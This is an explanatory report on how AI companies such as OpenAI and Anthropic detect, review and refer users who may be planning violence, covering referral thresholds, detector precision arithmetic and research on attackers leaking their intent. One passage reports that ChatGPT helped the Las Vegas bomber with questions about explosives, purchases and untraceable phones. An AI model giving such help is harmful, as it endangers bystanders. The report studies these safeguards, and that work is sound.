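# How AI companies monitor their models for users planning violence

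## Why AI companies watch for users planning violence

Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude check conversations for signs that a user means to hurt other people. Software does most of the checking, and staff do the rest. Watching how people use a model after its release is usually called monitoring. Based on what they find, companies can close an account or, more rarely, call the police. The violence discussed here is committed by one person or a small group, and includes shootings, bombings, stabbings and targeted killings.

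Suppose a user has spent four days writing to a chatbot about former colleagues who humiliated him. He has asked how long police usually take to reach an office building and has described people running, but he has given no names or date. Software has flagged the conversation for review, and an employee must decide what to do. The user may be drafting a screenplay or venting his anger, in which case a police visit would badly frighten him for no reason. If he is serious, closing his account would leave his plan intact and remove one place where someone might notice it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a similar decision in June 2025 about a Canadian user who later killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

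### Refusal, detection and response

Three safeguards bear on that user, and any of them can fail while the others work.

Companies train models before release to refuse requests for help with violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training models to turn down requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence without operational detail. A refusal does not by itself alert anyone at the company, and the user can still rephrase the question or type it into a search engine.

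Separate systems detect users planning violence by examining what they write and how they behave. OpenAI lists classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories, such as "violent planning" and "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. These systems can flag a conversation whether or not the chatbot refused a request.

Response is what the company does about a flag. Staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user, or make a referral, which means telling the police about a user without being asked. OpenAI makes referrals only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the rules for users of the Claude models, includes warnings and slower or limited access as well as termination.

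OpenAI's earlier *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the same division over the life of a model. The company trains the model in two stages, then tests it before release. It starts monitoring use, and acting on what it finds, only after release.

The Las Vegas bombing of New Year's Day 2025 shows how the safeguards can fail. Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier from Colorado, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of fuel and fireworks outside the Trump International Hotel. The explosion injured seven bystanders. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that five days before the explosion he asked ChatGPT about an explosive material, how much of it he could legally buy, what gun would set it off, where he could find supplies on his route, and which phones need no personal information to activate. ChatGPT helped him instead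 of refusing. OpenAI found the exchange only after the police had named the driver and an investigator at the company looked him up, when all it could do was hand over the logs.

Refusing a request is separate from detecting a user who may be planning violence. A chatbot can refuse without alerting anyone to the user, and it can answer while another system flags the exchange. Anthropic tells users that its real-time safeguards may block an output, and that a block does not in itself mean they have broken the rules.

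In some newer measures, detection triggers a response within the conversation, well short of a ban. Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) that OpenAI announced a plan on 30 October 2026 for ChatGPT to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on doing somebody else serious harm. OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings.

### What counts as planning

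Company rules on violence cover much more than planning. Anthropic, for example, forbids using its products to facilitate or promote "any act of violence or intimidation" against individuals, groups, animals or property. A narrower definition is more useful for judging detectors. From here on, violent planning means that a user is working towards an attack on real people. The typical steps are choosing a victim or place, getting weapons, setting a time, and doing reconnaissance, which means learning a building's layout, who guards it, or when the victim comes and goes. Targeting means choosing a particular person, group or place to attack.

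Few planners go through all of those steps in front of a chatbot. Livelsberger reportedly asked about means, purchases and concealment, but none of the questions quoted by The Star mentions a hotel or a day. OpenAI's criteria for going to the police also recognize that a user can pose a real danger without ever discussing the target, means and timing. A detector that requires every element will therefore miss some planners, but one that is triggered by any single element will also flag many crime writers.

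Many people talk to ChatGPT about violence without planning any. They try to understand attacks in the news, express fear or anger, and discuss violence as fiction, history or politics. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, added two more groups in The Star: people engaging in fantasy, and researchers who write convincing threats to test how a chatbot handles them. The researchers' threats are hard for a detector to distinguish from real ones because they are written to look real.

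The topic of a conversation does little to separate users planning violence from people with harmless reasons to ask about it. A thriller writer needs to know how a killer would get past the front desk. A woman afraid of her former husband may ask what he could do with a gun and her new address, and her questions will contain a named person, a weapon and a place. A planner's questions would differ mostly in how they connect to the user's own life, such as through a real address, a purchase he intends to make this week, or a grievance against someone he knows. Even these details are only signs, because companies cannot observe intent directly.

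People who have done this work disagree about how much a conversation reveals. Marple thinks a chatbot exchange is in some ways easier to judge than a web search, because it contains much more information than a cryptic search for a few alarming words. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, described an assessment that relies on facts from outside the exchange, such as where the user lives, what they have posted before and on other platforms, and whether they seem to have the means to follow through. He thinks a company cannot determine what is happening "behind the keyboard" but still has an ethical obligation to act. The two views are compatible, since a long conversation probably does help identify the cases worth a closer look, but a company needs other sources to find out whether the user owns a rifle.

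### Why catastrophic weapons get different safeguards

The frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for the dangers they rank highest do not cover ordinary violence. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July covers catastrophic risk, by which the company means harms on the order of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

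OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but was still applying it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A companion document written to comply with new laws, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, names nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among its key risks. These lists do not include a planned stabbing. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they deal with lesser harms by other means, which for Anthropic include its Usage Policy.

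Scale is the obvious reason a school shooting doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria for what it tracks, but the criteria also require the harm to be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A man with a legally bought rifle could have attacked a school in 2021 without AI. A chatbot might help him prepare or encourage him, and those are real worries, but they don't meet a criterion based on new capabilities.

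The difference in kind also changes which safeguard matters most. Anthropic applies its strictest filters to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Classifiers screen the exchange, trusted users can get exemptions, and the company pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards. Such a filter can rely largely on subject matter, because few people have any reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and those who do can often show that a laboratory employs them. Users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The expertise is also scarce, so withholding it hinders an attacker.

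Neither condition holds for most ordinary violence. Maps, opening hours and gun shop stock are public, so a refusal to repeat them delays an attacker by only a minute or so. Millions of people have innocent reasons to talk about guns, and it is hard to see how a company could verify that a user is a novelist or is merely angry with their boss. Refusal therefore prevents less harm here than it does with biological weapons, and more depends on recognising intent and on how the company responds.

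That contrast needs two qualifications. First, explosives fall between the two categories. Anthropic bans work on improvised explosive devices in the same clause as biological and nuclear weapons, and a request for bomb-making instructions is more suspicious than a question about rifles. Second, OpenAI has begun to restrict some subjects regardless of the user's intent. Under the October changes, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and it will not reconstruct which weapons an attacker used or how he got them, even where the facts are available elsewhere online. For teenagers, OpenAI will also restrict practical information on weapons and security systems even when a question appears harmless, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report. Rules like these save the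 company from having to judge intent, but they also restrict historians and students who have a good reason to ask.

For catastrophic risks, Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports and aims to have outsiders review them. Shootings fall outside both that policy and OpenAI's framework, so neither sets a comparable test for a system meant to catch someone planning one. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report on violence prevention for early 2027.

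### Four measures of a detector

Any claim that a detector "works" has to be broken into several numbers. Suppose a company checks 100 conversations. In 10 of them the user is planning violence, and the other 90 are harmless. The detector produces this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent planning | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The **base rate** is the share of checked conversations that are real cases, here 10 of 100, or 10%. **Recall** is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, here 8 of 17, or about 47%.

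The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. This detector wrongly flags only one in ten harmless conversations, but more than half of the flags that reviewers see are mistakes, because harmless conversations outnumber those of users planning violence nine to one. The imbalance is far greater in actual use.

The table also depends on knowing which ten users were planning violence, which is possible only because the example is invented. On a live service, a company can estimate precision by having staff read the flagged conversations, though they are still judging intent from text. Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed cases are among the conversations that staff haven't read. Companies learn of some when an attacker is named in the news, as Livelsberger was. They may never count a user who planned violence but lost interest or was talked out of it.

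### What a company can see

All of this presupposes that the company has the conversation in front of it, and that depends on how the user reaches the model.

In a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, the company runs the whole service. The user has an account, usually with an email address and a conversation history, and the company can suspend that account. The reviewer in the invented case could read four days of messages because they were all stored in one place.

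Businesses reach the same models through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and get a reply. A tutoring firm might have thousands of students talking to Claude under its single account. Unless the firm passes along a label for each student, Anthropic has no simple way to tell whether two worrying messages came from the same person, and banning the account would cut off the whole firm. Anthropic's rules nonetheless apply to the end users of other companies' products, and to customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, where yet another business stands between Anthropic and the person typing.

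Downloadable models, also called open-weight models, are the hardest for developers to monitor. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without their conversations passing through the developer's systems. The copy may still refuse some requests because of its training, but users can retrain it to weaken those refusals. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to detect and respond to signs of planned violence. The developer can still supply tools for this. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers written safety policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that other developers can use to build classifiers. A business serving teenagers has good reason to install such a classifier, but someone using a model on their own computer to plan an attack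 does not.

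## How a flagged conversation is handled, according to the companies

In April 2026, OpenAI said that when software flags a ChatGPT conversation for possible violence, people at the company decide whether to ban the user or call the police. The invented user who spent four days writing about former colleagues is a good test of this process because he has named no victim or date.

### From flag to police

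OpenAI's detection systems can flag a single conversation or a whole account. OpenAI does not disclose the score or the words that trigger a flag, which is understandable, since someone planning violence could use them to avoid being flagged. It says a flag is not conclusive by itself because software may detect signs of concern without fully capturing what the user intends.

A trained reviewer reads the conversation next. According to OpenAI, reviewers consider the exchange, the conversation around it, and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. It says they work in secure systems, with limited access to user information and a duty of confidentiality. In this case, the reviewer should read the man's other messages from the four days, not only the one that was flagged. She might find scene headings and a list of characters, which could suggest he is writing fiction, or his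 old employer's address, which could suggest he is planning a real attack.

The reviewer has to decide whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules and whether he may carry out an act of violence. The answers can differ. A student who jokingly threatens a teacher has broken the rules but may not be dangerous. The man with the grievance could be the most dangerous person in the queue even though he may have broken no rule, because a question about police response times is not clearly a request for help with violence. OpenAI's wording allows reviewers to act for either reason.

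Reviewers can dismiss a flag or give it low priority. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Users can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews the decision, but it doesn't say who does the review or whether users learn which messages led to the ban. OpenAI doesn't disclose most bans for violence to anyone but the user.

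OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for a limited number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk using "structured criteria". In threat assessment, the work of judging whether a particular person is likely to attack, that phrase usually means a fixed set of questions that assessors answer about every case. The fixed questions make two assessors more likely to agree about the same case, and less likely to base their judgment on one vivid sentence. OpenAI does not list its criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help it with difficult cases.

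If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. It does not automatically refer banned users to them. For example, it closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police.

In its April account, OpenAI gives no target for how soon a reviewer should open a flag or how long an investigation may last. This is a serious omission because the threshold depends on how imminent the violence is. If the man means to go to the office on Friday, a review that begins the following Monday would come too late. OpenAI also doesn't say who finally decides whether to call the police, or how much of the conversation it gives them.

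### How OpenAI loosened its referral threshold

Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had described a simpler process. It is mainly about users in mental distress, but one paragraph covers users who plan to harm others. Software sent those users' conversations to a small team that knew the usage policies and could ban accounts. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer" the case to law enforcement. The paragraph doesn't mention a deeper investigation or help from behavioural experts.

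OpenAI disclosed more about the standard after the Tumbler Ridge killings. Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, on 26 February 2026, two days after a meeting with him and three other Canadian ministers. She said human reviewers had considered in June 2025 whether to refer the attacker's account to the police. From what OpenAI could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". That standard is hard to meet from a chat log, because a person can be close to violence without describing a plan to a chatbot.

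O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Several months before the letter, the company had begun working with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to determine when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk. A conversation can now meet the criteria even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI repeated this in April in almost the same words.

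The change matters for someone like the invented user, who has hinted at an office building but mentioned no weapon or day. If investigators had to find a target, a means and a time, they could at most ban him. Under the newer criteria, they could refer him based on his grievance, his four days of fixation and his interest in police response times. They could also refer a screenwriter who had asked the same things, so catching more real threats probably also means that a somewhat larger share of referrals are mistaken.

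The published wording changed less than the criteria did. "Imminent threat" became "imminent and credible risk", and "may refer" became a statement that OpenAI notifies the police. Those differences don't reveal much, since companies draft blog posts less carefully than legislators draft statutes. The word "imminent" remained, and it is now the hardest to interpret. If a threat can qualify without the user mentioning a time, investigators must infer that an attack is close from other signs, such as a recent gun purchase or a goodbye to a relative. OpenAI does not say whether "imminent" means hours, days or weeks.

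O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The attack came months after the ban. This suggests that either OpenAI now counts violence as "imminent" over a fairly long period, or it would refer such an account because of how alarming the messages are, regardless of when an attack is likely.

The statement is also hard to test. By February OpenAI knew what the user had gone on to do, and people who know an outcome tend to find it foreseeable. OpenAI could test the statement more fairly by mixing that account's messages with those of other users banned for violence and giving them all to reviewers who did not know the case. O'Leary mentions no such exercise, and she does not say how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria.

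### What OpenAI promised Canada

O'Leary committed OpenAI to working further with the Canadian government and experts on its referral criteria, including how it assesses imminent and credible risk, and to being transparent about its reports to the police. OpenAI would also set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. A contact agreed in advance saves time, because an employee in San Francisco who is worried about a user in a small Canadian town would otherwise have to find out which force to call.

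OpenAI promised to point users in distress to services in their own country or region, such as local helplines, when it knows where they are. O'Leary also offered to help bring together Canadian groups and other AI companies to develop best practices for referrals and for how models behave when a conversation may involve violence, with particular attention to young people.

O'Leary also promised to strengthen OpenAI's existing system for detecting ban evasion, the return of a banned user through another account, and to give priority to finding the most dangerous repeat offenders. The system had missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI's April description of its process again lists detecting and stopping new accounts among the steps it may take after a ban, but the Tumbler Ridge case shows that such detection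 can fail.

OpenAI also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. These thresholds determine which conversations a person reads. If they are too high, more flexible referral criteria will not help with the conversations the software misses, because nobody will read them. OpenAI had acknowledged a similar problem in August 2025 with the classifiers that block harmful replies, which sometimes let through content they should have stopped, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was.

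### Self-harm, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. In August 2025 it said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", citing the private nature of ChatGPT conversations. That rule probably still holds, although OpenAI neither repeats nor withdraws it in its April 2026 account. There, OpenAI mentions notifying the police only for harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it describes crisis lines, encouragement to contact a professional or someone they trust, and, in the most serious cases, directions to emergency help.

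Some people, like the Las Vegas bomber Matthew Livelsberger, are a danger to both themselves and others. OpenAI does not discuss such cases, but a user who writes about dying together with the people he blames would presumably fall under its standard for harm to others.

Referring users to a crisis line is the least intrusive response, since the user alone decides whether to call. As of August 2025, ChatGPT directed people who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere.

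OpenAI can alert a teenager's parents without involving the police. Its parental controls, introduced in autumn 2025, let a parent link their account to a teenager's and change its settings, but not read the conversations. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

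Because adults have no parent to alert, OpenAI planned a trusted contact feature for them. It was exploring the idea in August 2025, and by April 2026 it expected to introduce the feature soon. Users would name someone to be notified when they might need more support. This could suit people who know they have bad periods, but it seems less likely to reach someone planning an attack, who would have good reason not to name a contact in advance.

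### The measures of October 2026

The changes OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 mostly concern what ChatGPT does before any employee reads the conversation. OpenAI expected to begin introducing them within weeks.

Some of ChatGPT's limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", according to OpenAI. It will withhold details of how past attackers got their weapons and avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. A historian might want such a comparison, but so might someone who hopes to outdo an earlier killer. People can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

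Other limits depend on the user. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a summary on a small AI news site, describes a rule that makes ChatGPT more cautious with information that could be misused if someone's recent chats contain warning signs. The invented user might therefore get a vaguer answer about building security on the fifth day than on the first. OpenAI was also working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without signs of violent intent.

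EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) adds that OpenAI's earlier rules already limited help that could let teenagers find or obtain weapons. Under the new rules, teenagers can still ask how to prevent or calm violence, and ChatGPT can help them approach a trusted adult. These rules depend on OpenAI correctly estimating a user's age from signals such as behaviour. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

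ChatGPT can now automatically end a chat that fixates on violence. This is much milder than a ban and fills a gap in the April process, where the main choices after a flag were to dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A crime writer whose chat is ended by mistake can start another, but a mistaken referral could lead to a police visit. OpenAI can therefore end chats on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. The company was still working on a way to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

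It is unclear how much effect the measures will have, because several depend on warning signs that OpenAI has not defined. Bot Mutiny notes that the company said it was still working on recognizing those signs reliably. OpenAI also did not say how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had banned or paused.

### A proposal to offer counselling

Ending a chat or banning a user may stop ChatGPT from helping, but it does nothing about the person's anger. Firstpost's *ChatGPT users showing extremist tendencies may soon be redirected* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes an attempt to address that anger. ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already connects users of AI services with crisis support for problems such as self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. When an AI system detects distress, ThroughLine can route the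 user to services in their region from a network of about 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

In April 2026 ThroughLine was exploring a similar service for violent extremism. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, was in talks with the Christchurch Call, an international initiative that began after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Under the proposal, a specialised chatbot would talk to users who showed early signs of extremist thinking and connect them with human support. Taylor said the chatbot would rely on expert input instead of a language model's general training data.

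The argument for the service is that banning people may make things worse. Experts cited by Firstpost warn that a ban can push someone towards less regulated platforms such as Telegram, where extremist ideas may go unchallenged. But the developers recognised that a clumsy intervention could also escalate the situation. They had not decided whether the service would alert the authorities in high-risk cases. That decision could determine who uses it, since people who suspect the counsellor will call the police have a strong reason not to talk.

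### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic also reports some users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) discusses two cases from 2026 that show part of its process. In one, according to a Florida arrest report, automated monitoring flagged a woman's messages to Claude, a human review team read them because they were so severe, and Anthropic then contacted law enforcement. This sequence resembles OpenAI's.

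The table compares the two companies. Most of OpenAI's column comes from its own description, while some of Anthropic's comes from these cases.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What software checks | What users write and how they behave | Messages to Claude, in the Florida case |
| Who reviews a flag | Trained staff, with experts for difficult cases | A human review team, in the Florida case |
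| Responses short of the police | Bans; from late 2026 also ended chats and paused accounts | Warnings, slower or limited access, termination |
| Stated threshold for telling the police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | None published, according to Brinsa |
| Appeal | Yes, against enforcement decisions | Yes, with a help article on warnings and appeals |

Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include the appeals article. They also cover crisis helplines in Claude and requests from law enforcement, which are separate from referrals.

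Brinsa, a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, objects that outsiders cannot see how Anthropic decided to call the police in the two cases, though he does not object to the decisions themselves. He argues that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do, but not who does it, how fast, at what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. In one case, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive on a Friday afternoon in August, and the company notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. A spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. Anthropic has not published a target for response time, so outsiders cannot tell whether that was slow by its own standards.

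The criticism also applies partly to OpenAI, which publishes a threshold but no review times. One good reason for secrecy is that people planning violence could use a precise threshold to learn what to leave out of their conversations. Knowing which official approves a referral seems less useful to them.

*AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there, looks for the same chain of decisions at more companies. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. According to Brinsa, the paper examines what Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu state publicly, including on their websites. This method can show what a company has told its users, but not whether it follows careful procedures that it keeps private or whether it neglects the ones it publishes.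 Meta also has less to disclose about the models it offers for download, since it cannot monitor the copies that other people run.

### Stated procedure and actual practice

Insider accounts and outside tests can begin to show whether a company follows its procedures. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who have millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. If the description is right, the delay before anyone opens a flag may matter more than the wording of the referral threshold. OpenAI's April account gives no staff numbers or waiting times that could confirm or contradict this.

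OpenAI may publish some of this information. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover the second half of 2026 and explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to safety problems. The report will include anonymised examples and what OpenAI calls relevant data. Updates will follow every six months. Review times and the results of appeals would be especially useful, because outsiders could compare them from one report to the next.

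Parental alerts are one part of the process that outsiders can test directly, by setting up a parent's account and waiting for the message. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, did this as part of a test of more than 4,000 prompts. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert arrived. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disputed the findings, saying much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

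Both versions could be accurate. New controls may need time to take effect. If so, the test found a gap that a parent who has just linked an account would not expect, but it did not show that alerts fail on older accounts. The test conversations were about self-harm and eating disorders, so they also do not show whether OpenAI tells parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

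## Why rare threats produce many false alarms

Users planning violence are far rarer on a real service than in the earlier table of 100 conversations, so even with a much better detector, reviewers could spend most of their day on false alarms from novelists and angry employees.

### The arithmetic of precision

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, depends on three other numbers. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

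precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are both real and flagged. The bottom adds the harmless cases that the detector flags by mistake. With the numbers from the earlier table, the formula gives 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or about 47%.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI reported in September 2026, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. This base rate and the error rates that follow are illustrative. A first detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 1,080 of the planners, but it also flags about 1.2 million harmless users. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users is planning violence.

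The flagged conversations then go through a second, slower check. It also has 90% recall, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless users who reach it.

| | Planning violence | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 1,080 | about 1.2 million | 0.09% |
| Passed on by the second stage | 972 | about 12,000 | 7.5% |

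After two good detectors, more than nine in ten of the remaining users are still harmless, and the company has missed 228 planners.

Nobody knows the true base rate of users planning violence. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a psychiatric case report, cites a global murder rate of 6.1 per 100,000 people in 2022, or a little over one per million people per week. One in a million is therefore a sensible starting point, but only a rough one, because many killers act without a plan, and people who do plan a killing often never carry it out or, in some cases, never mention it to a chatbot.

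Precision depends heavily on the base rate, even if the software stays the same. If the base rate were ten times higher, the two stages would find 9,720 planners alongside the same 12,000 or so false alarms, and precision would rise to about 45%. If it were ten times lower, they would find 97 planners and precision would fall to 0.8%.

The example also makes the second stage look better than it should by assuming that its mistakes are independent of the first stage's. Both stages read the same text, so if the first wrongly flags a realistic first-person thriller, the second is likely to do the same. If the second stage wrongly passed on 20% of the harmless users it saw instead of 1%, about 240,000 of them would remain, and precision would drop to 0.4%. The overlap also helps a little, because planners who reach the second stage have written plainly enough for the first to flag them. The second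 stage may therefore catch more than 90% of them, but this would add at most 108 people. A check that used different evidence, such as the account's earlier conversations, would probably repeat fewer of the first stage's mistakes.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether an error rate applies to users or to conversations. If the 0.1% applied to each conversation and each user had ten a week, a harmless user would have about a 1% chance of at least one false flag that week, assuming the errors were independent. The first stage would then flag 12 million people.

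### Where to set the threshold

Many detectors give each conversation a score, and the company flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more users who are planning violence, but it also flags more harmless users.

The number of reviewers can determine where a company sets its threshold. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each case and works 40 hours a week. The company would need about 5,000 reviewers to read everything the first stage flagged, and 54 to read what the second stage passed on. With only 20 reviewers, it can read 4,800 cases a week, so it must raise the threshold or let a queue build up. Suppose the stricter threshold passes on 4,000 harmless users and 60% of the planners who reach the second stage. Precision rises to about 14%, but the company finds 648 planners instead of 972. If it reported only precision, it would appear to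 have improved, although it was missing 324 more planners because it had too few reviewers.

The Pulitzer Center's description of a "tiny group" of reviewers suggests that OpenAI faces this constraint. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 15 a week, which is far fewer than the number of cases that reach reviewers in this example.

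Whether to call the police also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a user will attack, M the harm of an attack, k the chance that a police visit prevents it, and V the harm of a wrongful visit. Calling the police is worthwhile when p × k × M is greater than (1 − p) × V. If an attack is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful visit, and a visit prevents one attack in ten, the company should call the police whenever p is above about 1%.

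If every planner in the example went on to attack, that rule would send officers to nearly 13,000 homes a week, and about 12,000 of those visits would be mistakes. Few people would accept this, and the calculation leaves out how police and users would react. Police who receive thousands of poor tips will take each one less seriously, which lowers k. Users who hear about the visits may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it might have steered towards help. But a very high threshold is hard to defend to the family of someone killed by a user the company had flagged and dismissed.

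Doctors face the same conflict more openly. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) notes that tests for infectious disease are often designed to allow extra false positives to avoid missing contagious people, and that medical professionals then look into the cases. In policing, vendors or agencies often set the thresholds quietly. Some police agencies argue that acting on imperfect signals is better than missing a serious risk, according to Techdirt (2026), but acting on them exposes more people to police attention. AI companies' flagging thresholds are just as hidden from the public.

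Companies can ease the conflict by using milder responses when the evidence is weaker. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes that companies tell the police only about credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, after human review. It suggests the 988 crisis line as possible support for users in crisis. The proposed standard for telling the police is stricter than OpenAI's because it requires a specific threat, while OpenAI does not require a stated target, means and timing.

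### How often attackers reveal their intent

Threat assessment specialists call it leakage when a would-be attacker tells a third party that they intend to do harm. *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026), by the US research organisation CNA, describes a man preoccupied with school shootings who revealed his intentions to someone he had been in hospital with. That person told the police, which prevented the attack.

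Estimates of how many attackers leak their intentions range from under half to nearly nine in ten, largely because researchers choose their cases differently. In *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026) found that 150 of 175 perpetrators of mass public shootings in the United States, or 85.7%, had leaked. But the study covered only shootings with identified warning behaviours and communications before the attack, which were 171 of the 370 between 1999 and 2024. If none of the other 203 perpetrators leaked, the share across all 370 shootings would be about 40%.

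Two studies that did not select cases for their warning signs give figures nearer the middle. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) examined 170 people who carried out US shootings with at least four deaths between 1966 and 2019, and found that 79 (46.5%) had leaked. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, written for the FBI, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) found that 35 of 63 attackers (56%) had leaked. The FBI study used only cases with detailed police files and left out attacks that seemed spontaneous. Young attackers leaked more often in both studies. In Peterson's sample, 12 of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools had leaked, as had seven of the eight attackers under 18 in the FBI's.

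Much of this leakage would be of little use to a software company, although a rate of roughly half is encouraging for prevention. Of the 79 people who leaked in Peterson and colleagues' study, only 35 mentioned a shooting, while the others spoke of violence more generally. Most leaked in person, and only ten leaked online. Some online leaks also come too late. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Robert Bowers, who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, posted nothing that counted as leakage until about a minute before he began.

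A private chat with a chatbot may not count as leakage, because no third party sees it unless the company does. Many people planning attacks would use the chatbot for research instead of confessing to it. Schildkraut and colleagues found that 45 of the 175 perpetrators they studied had researched a location and 14 had studied the police response, which is what the invented user with the grievance asked about. His question is a warning sign, but a detector that flagged only such questions would miss most attackers.

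### How few people who voice violent thoughts attack

The leakage studies look at known attackers and measure how many leaked their plans beforehand. A reviewer has to estimate how likely the writer of a violent message is to attack. Knowing that half of attackers leak isn't enough to estimate this, just as knowing a detector's recall isn't enough to determine its precision.

Violent thoughts are common. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, an article about a questionnaire on such thoughts, cites a study in which 68% of American undergraduates said they had at least once thought about killing someone. *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* surveyed 5,726 Chinese adolescents and found that 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% plans, 1.3% preparation and 0.6% an attempt, so about 16 times as many reported thoughts as reported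 an attempt.

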